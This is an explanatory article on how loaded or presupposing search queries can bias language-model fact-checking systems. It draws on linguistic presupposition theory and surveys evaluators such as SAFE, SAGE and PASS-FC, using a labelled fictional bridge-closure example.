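# How the wording of search queries biases fact-checking by language models

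## How a language model checks a claim by searching

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a statement is true. In current systems, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) receives the statement, or *claim*. It searches the web or a fixed collection of documents for evidence, reads what it finds and gives a judgement, or *verdict*. A system that works this way is a *search-based evaluator*. To search, the model has to turn the claim into a query. A query that repeats the claim's words, or takes part of the claim for granted, may return pages that tend to confirm the claim.

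Evaluators use search because language models are poor judges from memory. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) compared models' judgments of answers to factual questions with and without web search. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one source, its agreement with human annotators rose from 0.38 without search to 0.70 with it, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Without search, the judges erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Search is therefore useful mainly for contradicting wrong answers that the model would tend to accept, which it can't do if it returns only pages that agree with them.

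### From a text to a claim

The example used throughout, including every document about it, is fictional. A user asks a chatbot about traffic in a town, and the chatbot mentions the Harlow Bridge and adds, "It was closed in 2024 because of faulty steel." In the example, engineers closed the bridge in 2024 because its cables had corroded, so the chatbot is right about the year but wrong about the cause.

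Most evaluators begin by splitting a long answer into separate claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the full instructions for one such procedure, in which an earlier model, o3, first lists every relevant factual claim in an answer. In the worked example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an attorney, and a real answer can yield up to a hundred.

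Each claim then has to make sense to someone who has not seen the text around it. *TriQua* (2026) instructs a model to read the claim alone and look for words that depend on the surrounding text or situation: pronouns, phrases like "the study", relative times and places ("next year", "locally") and comparisons ("other"). Claims from public life also depend on context that is missing. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) give the example "unemployment is rising", which nobody can check without knowing where and when. For *AVERITEC*, their collection of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, annotators added the missing context by hand.

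The order of these steps varies. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) picks out a checkable sentence, makes it stand alone and then splits it, but can stop early if the sentence can't be fixed. In the bridge example, replacing "It" with the name gives "The Harlow Bridge was closed in 2024 because of faulty steel". A fine-grained splitter might also separate the closure from its cause. If the claim is kept whole, it has one undisputed part and one disputed part, which is common in real claims and makes the next step harder to do well.

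Rewriting a claim can also introduce errors, so under OpenAI's instructions, the checker should not count an error if the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original answer.

### Writing the query

The model now has a claim and needs a query. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, prompt GPT-3.5 with the rewritten statement and, where an earlier search has taken place, with the previous queries and the passages they found. Within instructions of that kind the model has a lot of freedom. Four of the things it could write about the bridge are:

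- **Copied:** "Harlow Bridge closed 2024 faulty steel". The query consists mostly of the claim's own words.
- **Presupposing:** "why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge". The disputed cause is now settled, and the query only seeks an explanation of it.
- **Neutral:** "Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause". The query names the disputed matter and leaves the answer open.
- **Opposing:** "Harlow Bridge closure steel not to blame". The query looks for evidence against the claim.

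A *loaded query* is any query whose words, assumptions or direction favour one verdict. The copied and presupposing queries can both be loaded in favour of the claim, and the opposing query is deliberately loaded against it. The neutral query also assumes that the bridge closed in 2024, which is harmless here because nobody disputes the closure. If the bridge had never closed, the same query would be presupposing, so neutrality depends on both the wording and which part of the claim is in doubt.

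### Searching and reading

Evaluators find documents in two main ways. *Keyword search* ranks documents, usually with a formula called BM25, by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. *Embedding search* uses a model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. A page about corroded cables can therefore match a query about structural decay even if they share no words. *Re-ranking* may follow either method, with a slower model rescoring and reordering a short list of results.

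Real systems run these steps in sequence. The baseline that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built sends its queries to Google, splits the resulting pages into sentences, and uses BM25 to rank the sentences against the claim, regardless of the query, keeping the top hundred. It then generates a question for each remaining sentence, and BERT, a small language model trained for the task, re-ranks the question-sentence pairs and keeps three. In a design like this, the claim's wording still affects which evidence is selected after the search, so replacing a query copied from the claim with a neutral one would remove only part of the wording's influence.

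A search passes only a few texts to the model. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, take the top five results per query from an embedding search over a collection of documents prepared for each claim. Huang and Chen take three passages per query from a collection of 33 million Wikipedia passages. Because so few texts are retrieved, a modest change in the ranking can decide whether any *counter-evidence* (documents that count against the claim) reaches the model.

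A document is *surfaced* when it appears in the search results and *opened* when the model reads its full text. Badshah and colleagues' evaluator reads up to three snippets per query and opens no documents. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives its model two tools, one that returns a ranked list with snippets and one that fetches a chosen page. The trained model averages 6.72 searches and 2.35 page visits per claim. A visit does not count as opening the page, because the model sees only a summary written by a second model. The first model writes the goal that guides the summary, so a loaded phrase could appear there too, though *OpenFC* does not test for this.

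### Giving a verdict

Most evaluators choose among three or four labels. *Supported* means that the evidence backs the claim, and *refuted* means that the evidence contradicts it. *Not enough evidence* means that the search results don't justify either label. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not imply the claim is false. Some systems add *conflicting evidence*. Wang and colleagues use this label only when there is credible, directly relevant evidence on both sides and no sufficient basis for resolving the conflict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use it more broadly, and include claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

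The same evidence can lead to different verdicts under these definitions. Suppose the search about the bridge finds a news page that blames the steel and an engineers' report that blames the cables. Under the AVERITEC baseline's fixed rule, one supporting and one refuting item make the claim *conflicting*. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the engineers' report might well be decisive, and the verdict would be *refuted*. The three-label instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026) allow *refute* only when no result supports the contradicted part, so the same two pages give *not enough evidence*. Huang and Chen use only *supported* and *not supported*. Two studies could therefore give their evaluators the same change in evidence and report quite different numbers of changed verdicts.

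Under the fixed rule, a single misread page can also overturn a verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that even with evidence collected by humans, only 10% of the claims their baseline labelled *conflicting* were labelled correctly. The model had often mistaken a question that only added context to a true claim for evidence against that claim.

### Searching again

An evaluator need not stop after one search. *Veri-R1* (2025) gives a compact notation for the whole process:

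T = (p, (s₁, i₁, t₁), …, (s_k, i_k, t_k), a)

Here p is a plan, each round consists of a search s, the information i that it returns and a step of reasoning t, and a is the final answer. Each search after the first can depend on everything before it. A loaded first query might do little damage if the model detects that something is missing and writes a fairer query next. It might also do more damage than it would in a single search, if the model then searches for a detail from the first slanted page. To avoid a loaded first query, Badshah and colleagues have their evaluator write it from the original question alone, without assuming that the answer under examination is correct, and search for the missing information later.

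How much a model can correct depends on how often it searches again. Huang and Chen allow at most two searches per statement, and OpenAI's instructions allow three per claim. A higher limit doesn't guarantee more searches. Wang and colleagues gave every model in their main comparison up to 30 tool calls, but Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, averaged only 1.18 searches before giving a verdict, so a model like this relies almost entirely on its first query. After training specifically for fact-checking, the same model averaged the 6.72 searches mentioned above.

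### What the verdicts are for

One use is to score how factual a model's answers are. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the standard approach, shared by evaluators such as SAFE, as splitting an answer into pieces and checking each against retrieved documents. OpenAI used its three-search procedure to report that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. A grader biased towards accepting claims would lower both models' measured error rates, and the comparison would hold only if the bias were equal for both. OpenAI compared a separate grader, used on prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic, with human judgements and found 75% agreement on whether claims were factual. After inspecting the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. This is reassuring about that grader on that traffic, but it doesn't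 show how the three-search procedure behaves.

Evaluators also check public claims, such as those made by politicians or spread on social media. Systems still fall well short on AVERITEC, a standard test for this. Chen and colleagues' best configuration reaches 76.9% accuracy.

The third use is training. Huang and Chen use verdicts to train a model to produce more of its good sentences, where a sentence counts as good only if the evaluator rates every statement in it as supported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two that use retrieval-based checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a score for each attempt. If the evaluator errs in a consistent direction, such training would presumably teach the model the same error. For example, a checker that accepts confident claims too readily would reward the model for making them.

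Searches take time, which pushes training setups towards using few of them and makes it tempting to skip second and third queries. In a comparison in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an evaluator called VeriScore made about 33 search calls and took 234.5 seconds when it ran them one after another, or 10.9 seconds in parallel. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also calls existing evaluators too slow to score answers during training.

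### How much depends on the query

Much of the error in fact-checking by language models probably comes from retrieval. Chen and colleagues report that language-model fact-checkers in earlier work were 54.2 to 72.8% accurate with automatically retrieved evidence and more than 81.6% accurate with evidence that humans had collected. These figures come from different systems, so they give only a rough estimate of the gap. In their own, better-controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues turned the working guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions that the model could consult. This raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and most of the gain came from using the instructions during retrieval. But the instructions also cover judging and cross-checking sources, so better-worded queries may account for only some of the improvement.

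Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims by hand. Googling the claim and the baseline's generated questions returned useful evidence for 9 of them, while searching with the questions that human annotators had written would have found correct evidence for 16. The difference is large, but the sample is tiny, and the annotators had an advantage beyond phrasing because they had read the professional fact-check and knew what to ask about.

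A query can thus fail because its writer did not think of the right thing to search for, or because its wording biased the results, and these problems need different remedies. To isolate the effect of wording, one would run the four Harlow Bridge queries with the same claim, search engine and model, and measure how much the evidence and the verdict change.

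## Recognising a query that assumes its claim

Comparing loaded queries with neutral ones requires telling them apart. This can be difficult because the assumption in a loaded query usually comes from its grammar rather than from any word that looks biased.

Linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes it as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, rather than as the main point of what they say. One of its examples is "China has stopped stockpiling metals". The main point is that China doesn't stockpile metals now, but the speaker takes for granted that it used to.

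### Testing for a presupposition

The usual way to find a presupposition is to deny the sentence, or turn it into a question, and see what remains. Ordinary consequences of the sentence disappear, while presuppositions usually stay. The claim about the Harlow Bridge gives three versions:

- The Harlow Bridge was closed in 2024 because of faulty steel.
- The Harlow Bridge was not closed in 2024 because of faulty steel.
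- Was the Harlow Bridge closed in 2024 because of faulty steel?

All three presuppose that Harlow Bridge exists and, on the most natural reading, that it closed in 2024. Only the positive statement commits the speaker to the steel being the cause. The claim therefore asserts its cause without presupposing it, so a model that simply turns the claim into a yes/no question leaves the cause open.

For the query "why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge", the negation test applies to a possible answer rather than to the question, because negating the question gives "why did faulty steel *not* close the Harlow Bridge", which assumes the opposite. One possible answer is "It was because of cracks that faulty steel closed the bridge", and its negation is "It was not because of cracks that faulty steel closed the bridge". These differ on whether cracks were the reason, but both assume that faulty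 steel closed the bridge.

Questions allow a more direct test. According to the logicians Belnap and Steel, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, a question presupposes a statement if and only if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. In the example, corroded cables closed the bridge, so "why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge" has no true answer. One can only reject the question ("it didn't, the cables had corroded"). Belnap and Steel call this a *corrective* answer, and most theorists don't count it as a direct one. "What closed the Harlow Bridge" does have a true direct answer, and so does the yes/no question, namely "no". But a bare "no" doesn't always correct the false claim. In reply to "did the council know that faulty steel closed the bridge", it leaves unchallenged the claim that faulty steel was the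 cause.

Many queries aren't sentences, so they can't be negated, but an auditor can spell the keywords out as a question. "Harlow Bridge closed 2024 faulty steel" could stand for either the yes/no question or the "why" question, so the string alone does not presuppose the cause. The model that wrote it may still have believed that the steel was faulty. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that we should study what people presuppose when they speak, rather than what sentences presuppose. An auditor who has the model's written reasoning can check it for the belief, but if only the query is available, the safe label is *copied*.

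### Words and constructions to look for

Linguists call the words and constructions that carry presuppositions *triggers*. The table gives an example of each common kind.

| Trigger | Example query | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the …") | who supplied the faulty steel in the Harlow Bridge | The bridge contained faulty steel |
| "Why" question | why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge | Faulty steel closed the bridge |
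| "How" question | how did faulty steel weaken the Harlow Bridge | Faulty steel weakened the bridge |
| "Which" question | which steel defect closed the Harlow Bridge | A steel defect closed the bridge |
| Change-of-state verb ("stop", "continue") | when did the council stop using faulty steel | The council used faulty steel |
| Factive verb ("know", "regret") | did the council know that faulty steel closed the Harlow Bridge | Faulty steel closed the bridge |
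| Cleft ("it was … that") | was it faulty steel that closed the Harlow Bridge | Something closed the bridge |

The cleft has nearly the same words as the "why" question, but it assumes only the closure and leaves the steel in question. After finding a trigger, one therefore also has to work out which part of the query it covers.

"Why" questions also presuppose more than the fact they ask about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account, in which a "why" question has a topic and a set of alternatives. The question presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false and that something explains the difference. "Why did the Harlow Bridge close in 2024" might mean why this bridge and not the next one along the river, or why in 2024 and not earlier. Corroded cables would answer the first question, while the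 date of an inspection might answer the second. A "how" question works in much the same way when "how" means "in what way". "How long was the Harlow Bridge closed" asks only for a length of time, but it still presupposes that the bridge closed.

A list of triggers will also flag some harmless queries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presupposition explains that "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not presuppose a knave, because the "if" clause supplies one. Likewise, "if faulty steel closed the Harlow Bridge, who supplied it" leaves the cause open, but a script searching for trigger words might wrongly reject it. The tests are also imperfect. "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too" is so awkward that negation reveals little about "too". "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "if the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.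 The encyclopedia therefore recommends trying several forms of a sentence before deciding.

### Why false assumptions get through

In conversation, people often let a false presupposition pass. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that when a speaker says something that requires a presupposition that isn't yet in place, the presupposition "springs into existence", provided that nobody objects. In this process, called *accommodation*, the listener accepts an assumption in order to go on. Lewis contrasts it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four.

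That proviso about objections is crucial. Lewis imagines a listener who interrupts with "But France has three kings!", whereas a keyword search has no listener and no step at which it could reject the question. The results go back to the model that wrote the assumption into the query, so the assumption will be corrected only if a page contradicts it or the model detects its own mistake.

Human listeners accept presupposed information only if it is uncontentious and unremarkable. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of someone who has to take a pet to the vet. A listener who knows nothing about the speaker's pets will accept "my dog" more readily than "my penguin". Faulty steel is also easy to accept, because it is an ordinary reason for a bridge to close, and this makes it dangerous to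 get wrong. Language models are poor at objecting even when the assumption comes from someone else. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026), reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false presuppositions in users' queries.

### Shared words, assumed content and direction

A query can favour a verdict in three ways: it can share the claim's words, assume the disputed part of the claim, or target pages that would support one verdict, which is its *direction*. These often occur together but don't have to, so how closely a query resembles the claim is not enough to measure how loaded it is.

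The claim has six content words: Harlow, Bridge, closed, 2024, faulty and steel. The table shows how many of them each query repeats, counting "close" and "closure" as matches for "closed".

| Query | Shared words | Assumes the steel was the cause? | Looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Bridge closed 2024 faulty steel | 6 | No | Either verdict |
| why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge | 5 | Yes | Support |
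| evidence that faulty steel closed the Harlow Bridge | 5 | No | Support |
| price of replacing the faulty steel that closed the Harlow Bridge | 5 | Yes | Neither verdict |
| Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause | 4 | No | Either verdict |
| Harlow Bridge closure steel not to blame | 4 | No | Refutation |
| Harlow Bridge faulty steel debunked | 4 | No | Refutation |
| why did defective metal shut the Harlow crossing | 1 | Yes | Support |

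The neutral query and the two that look for refutation each share four words with the claim, so a simple measure of overlap can't distinguish them. Counting only the disputed words, "faulty" and "steel", would correctly give the neutral query a score of zero, but it would also give zero to "why did defective metal shut the Harlow crossing", which presupposes the whole disputed cause. Measuring overlap is therefore a good way to find queries that copy the claim's wording, but it is unreliable for finding queries that presuppose the claim.

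Whether a query assumes its claim is also separate from whether it seeks support or refutation. "Evidence that faulty steel closed the Harlow Bridge" looks for support but does not presuppose the claim, because there can be evidence for something false. The query about the price of replacing the steel presupposes the cause but looks for something that has no bearing on the verdict. An evaluator could easily write a query like that in a second or third search, after an early page had mentioned faulty steel. A query can also presuppose that the claim is false, as "Why was steel not to blame for the Harlow Bridge closure" does, and it is still loaded even though the claim in this example is false.

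Experiments can mix these properties. Sathyanathan and colleagues used a five-level scale from earlier work on health questions. The first three levels are a neutral request for information, a tentative belief, and a clear presupposition, which typically also refers to existing evidence for the claim. The top two are a request and then a demand for an article that supports the claim. Both the assumption and the direction get stronger along this scale, so if a model does worse at the higher levels, the scale alone can't show which is responsible.

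### Hard cases

The query "Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause" is neutral only while nobody disputes the closure. If an evaluator checks the closure and its cause as separate claims, the query is neutral for the claim about the cause but assumes the claim about the closure. An auditor therefore cannot classify queries from a log that records only the queries and not the claims they were used to check.

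An evaluator doesn't know in advance which part of a claim is wrong, so the cautious approach is to treat every part that the verdict depends on as disputed until there is evidence for it. Once a reliable page has confirmed the closure, the evaluator can use the word "closure" in its next query without making the query loaded on that point.

"Was the bridge closed because of faulty steel?" is harder to classify. It presupposes no cause and can be answered "no", but it names only one candidate, so a report on the corroded cables that never mentions steel answers it only indirectly. Any fault is in its wording rather than its assumptions. Adding a second candidate makes the question look more balanced but may make it assume more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", which on one reading presupposes that Jones lives in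 one of the three. Similarly, "was it faulty steel or an earthquake that closed the Harlow Bridge" can presuppose that one of the two was the cause, when neither was.

No query can avoid assumptions altogether. Even a name normally presupposes that its bearer exists, and without the name of the bridge there would be little to search for. Abrusán (2020), in *Presuppositions*, asks whether a language without presuppositions is possible, and invites the reader to try it with the first sentence of *Wuthering Heights*. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) instructs a model to list a question's presuppositions and tells it that there will always be at least one. That is true, but it doesn't help to separate queries that assume their claim from queries that don't.

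*What Makes a Good Query* (2026) instead labels queries by whether they contain a "nontrivial" presupposition. It gives "Who is the king of France now?" as an example that does and "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" as one that doesn't. Yet both questions assume that something exists, and the main difference is that the book exists and the king doesn't. A model therefore has to know whether an assumption is true before it can apply the label, and it doesn't know that for a claim it is still checking. It is better to ask whether the verdict depends on the assumption, which a model can answer without knowing whether the assumption is true.

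Occasionally the verdict depends on whether the thing named in the claim exists. If the chatbot had invented the Harlow Bridge, any query about its closure would wrongly assume there was such a bridge, and the evaluator would do better to look for a list of the town's bridges. The claim would also be hard to label. Bertrand Russell held that a sentence about a nonexistent king of France is false, which would make the claim about the bridge *refuted*. P. F. Strawson held that such a sentence can be neither true nor false, and none of the usual labels means that.

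### A checklist

1. Write down the claim and the part of it that is still in doubt. For the bridge, this is the cause.
2. Compare the words. If the query consists mostly of the claim's own words, it is copied. Note whether the disputed words are among them, and whether the query names only one possible answer.
3. Look for assumptions. Spell the query out as a question and suppose that the disputed part is false. If the question then has no true direct answer, the query is presupposing. Repeat the test supposing that the disputed part is true, to catch a query that takes the claim's falsity for granted. If a string of keywords can be spelled out in several ways, call it presupposing only if every version fails.
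4. Check the direction. Ask what kind of page would satisfy the query, and whether that page would support the claim, count against it or do neither. A query written to find evidence against the claim is opposing.
5. Call the query neutral only if it names the disputed matter and nothing in its words, assumptions or direction favours one verdict.

The query "Harlow Bridge steel supplier lawsuit" shares three words with the claim, including "steel". As a full question, it might be "has anyone sued the supplier of the Harlow Bridge's steel?" That question has a true answer even if the steel was sound, so the query does not presuppose that the steel was at fault. But it is aimed at pages that would mostly blame the steel, so it still favours the claim without copying or presupposing it.

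## How fact-checking systems turn claims into queries

The query a model writes depends largely on what the designers show it and what they ask it to find. Some evaluators show the model the whole claim, including the disputed part, while others withhold that part, at least for the first search.

### SAFE and its successors

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for many later systems. Like the evaluators described earlier, it splits a long answer into self-contained facts and searches for evidence on each, but it first drops facts irrelevant to the user's question. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 Turbo and searched Google through a service called Serper. By default, SAFE searches five times per fact and keeps the top three results each time (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *How Does Response Length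 Affect Long-Form Factuality*, 2025).

Huang and Chen built their evaluator on SAFE's design. In their prompt, the model's goal is to find evidence that "either supports or does not support" the statement being checked. The model may issue one query, which should return information that earlier searches did not.

"Does not support" is much weaker than "contradicts", so the prompt's wording is less even-handed than it sounds. A page about the town's bus routes doesn't support the claim that faulty steel closed the Harlow Bridge, but it doesn't contradict it either. Nothing in the prompt tells the model to look specifically for counter-evidence or suggests that it consider other answers, such as another cause for the closure. The prompt also doesn't restrict the query's wording, so a model that pastes the whole statement into its first search has followed the instructions.

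Five searches about one claim can return the same evidence more than once. Zhao and colleagues found many duplicates among SAFE's search results. In one example, SAFE checked the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. The first, second and fifth searches all returned the snippet "75 wins & 50 nominations". Those figures covered awards of every kind, but SAFE treated the 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim.

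These snippets also show some of SAFE's query words, because Google lists which words of a query are missing from a page. For the claim about *City of God*, the missing word was "count", which is not in the claim and suggests that the query asked for the number of nominations. For the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays throughout his career, the missing words included "career" and "plays", which are in the claim, and "performances" and "theater", which are not. SAFE probably did more than paste in the claim in these two cases, and its mistake about the film seems to come from misreading a snippet rather than from a loaded query.

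Zhao and colleagues also compared SAFE's verdicts with the majority view of three human annotators on 786 facts from generated biographies. SAFE agreed with the humans on 84.48% of them. FActScore, an older evaluator that checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 69.97%. BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own evaluator, agreed on 89.31%. It starts with a Wikipedia page and sends a single query to Google only if that page doesn't support the fact. BAFE also differs from SAFE in its first source and in reading the titles of search results as well as the snippets, so its higher agreement doesn't prove that one query is better than five.

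SAFE did much worse on other material. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 59.2% for SAFE with GPT-3.5 Turbo across five datasets, while labelling every claim true would have scored 58.8%. Accuracy makes SAFE look little better than this rule because many of the datasets contain mostly true claims. On macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, SAFE scored 58.3 and the always-true rule 36.2. These figures are mainly of historical interest because they describe an evaluator built on a much older model. Later search-based evaluators include BAFE, PASS-FC and Veri-R1 in 2025 and OpenFC in 2026.

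### Searching with the claim itself

In some systems, a program copies words from the claim into a search query before any model writes one. *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines* (Prieto-Chavana, Weeds and Weir, 2023) describes several early examples. Popat and colleagues (2016) put the full text of each claim into Google. Karadzhov and colleagues (2017) kept the claim's names and its highest-ranked verbs, nouns and adjectives, and limited the query to roughly five to ten words. For the Harlow Bridge claim, either method would very likely send "faulty steel" to the search engine. The AVERITEC baseline also searches Google for the claim.

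HerO, another fact-checking system, has a model write an imagined fact-checking article about the claim, then uses the article to retrieve documents. The article contains far more than a query does, and will probably name a cause for the bridge's closure and may reach a verdict. Retrieval then favours documents that resemble the article. The article can therefore be loaded even if nobody has asked a loaded question. One experiment deliberately biased HerO's articles to study the effect.

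### Keeping the answer out of the first query

SAGE can leave the answer out of its first query, as noted earlier, because it always has a question to start from. Badshah and colleagues define the query and the reflection that follows each search like this:

qᵢ = Q(x, Mᵢ₋₁)

rᵢ = Φ(x, ŷ, Eᵢ)

Here x is the question, ŷ is the answer under examination, Eᵢ is a summary of the evidence from round i, and M is a memory of all earlier queries, summaries and reflections. The first formula does not include ŷ. The answer affects later queries through the reflection r, in which the model compares ŷ with the evidence and notes what is still missing. The reflection goes into M, which the model uses to write its next query.

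The answer's words can therefore get into the second and third queries, but they don't necessarily bias the search in the answer's favour. In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, the question is when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball, and the answer gives a date in 2012. The first query, "last perfect game in MLB history", turned up a game from 2023. The next, "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012", took its year from the answer, but any game that matched it would prove the answer wrong. In another example, the answer gave the tennis player Sherwood Stewart's birth year as 1957. The second query, "Sherwood Stewart tennis birthdate", left out the year and turned up the correct one, 1946.

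This method keeps assumptions in the answer out of the first query, but assumptions in the question can still enter it. If a user asks "why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge?", SAGE starts from a question that already assumes the cause. The method is also harder to apply to a claim from the middle of a long answer, because the claim doesn't come with its own question. A person or model would first have to turn the claim into "what closed the Harlow Bridge in 2024?", which means deciding which part to leave out.

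It is unclear how much hiding the answer improves the verdicts. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, a simple judge with one search agreed with humans at a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for SAGE limited to one search. Badshah and colleagues credit the difference to SAGE's summary and reflection steps. But in the main text of their paper, the simple judge's query comes from the question, while in the appendix the judge sees both the question and the answer when it writes the query. If the appendix is right, hiding the answer may explain some of the gain.

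### Two queries per claim

PASS-FC gives the model the claim, the time it applies to and a short description of each person or thing it names. The model then writes two queries, one for precision (returning few irrelevant pages) and one for recall (missing few relevant ones). The prompt asks for direct, clear queries and explains Google's search operators, such as quotation marks for an exact phrase, but it does not ask for evidence against the claim.

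The examples in the prompt probably matter more than its instructions. For the claim that Michael Phelps is the most decorated Olympian, the example queries are "Who is the most decorated Olympian of all time?" and "Michael Phelps". For the claim that the rock band Tesla formed in 1984, the query asks when the band formed, without giving the year. Both examples show the model how to leave out the disputed detail. For the third claim, that apples have various uses in cooking, the query is "Apple's application in culinary", which most naturally presupposes that they do. That is harmless for apples, but a model following the same pattern could turn "the Harlow Bridge contained faulty steel" into "Harlow Bridge's faulty steel".

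The rule for searching again also treats true and false verdicts differently. In Zhuang's main experiments, the evaluator could start a second round of searching only if it had found the claim contradicted or the evidence inconclusive. If a loaded first query led it to accept a false claim, it could not search again and correct the mistake. This could make the evaluator too lenient, although Zhuang did not test for that.

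In one of Zhuang's worked examples, the disputed figure enters the queries in the second round. The claim, dated 30 October 2020, was that more than 225,000 people had died of covid-19. The first two queries asked for the death toll in or by October 2020, without mentioning the figure. They returned a count of 219,660 for 28 October, and the model judged the claim false. It then searched for "COVID-19 death toll exceeding 225,000 by October 30, 2020", along with neutral queries in Spanish and Portuguese, and changed its verdict to true.

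The loaded query alone does not explain this reversal. Its printed result gives 222,625 deaths, which is below the claimed 225,000, and the figure that supported the claim, 226,711, came from the Spanish query. The model also wrote that 222,625 was above 225,000, so an arithmetic error contributed to a verdict that Zhuang counts as correct.

Zhuang also replaced PASS-FC's structured queries with plain questions, and average accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.7%. This suggests that search operators help a little. The comparison doesn't test the effect of loaded wording, because either kind of query can be neutral or loaded.

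### Comparing generated queries with human ones

Prieto-Chavana and colleagues first watched sub-editors check facts at a major British newspaper. The sub-editors usually started with a web search and changed the query if no suitable page appeared. To collect data, the researchers had annotators follow a similar process with claims from 100 articles in *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. The annotators searched with Bing and revised their queries as often as they liked. They recorded the final query and, as the target, the highest-ranked page that could settle the claim.

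The researchers then measured how much text the human and generated queries shared, and whether the generated query brought the target page into Bing's top ten results. Because Bing often returned different results for the same query, they ran each query three times. The table gives the share of 390 claims for which the target appeared in at least two of the three runs. T5 is a small language model, which the researchers either prompted with three examples or trained on the human queries.

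| Query | Target page found |
|---|---|
| The whole claim | 17.2% |
| All noun phrases in the claim | 20.5% |
| T5, given three examples | 31.5% |
| All names in the claim | 32.3% |
| T5, trained on human queries | 41.8% |
| The human query | 93.6% |

The last figure makes the human queries look better than they were. The annotators chose each target page from the results of their own query, and the researchers dropped any claim whose query didn't find its target in at least half of 12 test runs. The generated queries may also have found other pages that were just as useful, but this measure counts a query as a failure if it misses the target page. The comparison among the automatic methods is fairer, although it still rewards finding the page a human happened to choose.

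Methods whose queries were closer to the human ones generally found the target page more often. But many queries that looked quite different from the human query reached the same page. In most of these cases the target was a Wikipedia article, and a single name was probably enough to find it. Some queries that closely resembled the human ones missed the page. Queries that just listed the names in a claim found the page for 30 claims on which the trained model failed.

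A loaded phrase may therefore do little harm when a name is enough to find good evidence. The study can't show whether this is true, because it checked only whether the target page appeared. A query containing "faulty steel" would count as a success even if it returned the engineers' report on the Harlow Bridge along with nine pages that repeat the false claim.

### Why models copy

None of the evaluator studies discussed here reports how often its queries copy or presuppose the claim. Badshah and colleagues sorted 299 of SAGE's queries by whether they were on topic, but an on-topic query can still presuppose the claim. The closest figure comes from Prieto-Chavana and colleagues, who found that in 6.7% of a sample of the trained T5 model's failures, the query repeated the claim word for word until it reached the length limit. This figure can't be generalized to other evaluators, because the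 sample excluded successful queries and T5 is far weaker than current models.

The simplest explanation for copying is that the prompt encourages it. Huang and Chen's prompt gives the model the full statement and no reason to leave anything out. The prompts for SAGE and PASS-FC steer the model away from the disputed detail, SAGE's by withholding the answer and PASS-FC's mostly by example. The first queries in their worked examples are neutral. The AVERITEC baseline's prompt asks for critical questions, which shows that designers can also steer the model toward the disputed detail. These examples fit the explanation, but the systems differ in much more than their prompts, and researchers tend to publish examples that show their system working. A proper test would change only the prompt and count the copied queries.

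Copying can also be useful because specific words help find the right page. The newspaper study partly supports this. Searching with only the names in a claim worked almost twice as well as searching with the whole claim, and a missing key term was the most common fault in the T5 model's failed queries, at 30%. It therefore helps to copy the words that identify the subject, as the human queries often did. For a claim that Galileo, the European satellite system, operates at a height of 23,000 km, the annotator searched for "galileo operating height" and left out the number.

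However, humans sometimes included the disputed detail. For a claim that Uber might face a tax bill of more than £2 billion, the query was "uber february £2billion". Sometimes the disputed detail is also the best way to identify the story, so leaving it out to keep the query neutral makes the right pages harder to find. "Harlow Bridge closure 2024" can stay neutral because the name and date are enough to identify the story. A claim about an unnamed bridge with faulty steel would be harder to search for without mentioning the steel.

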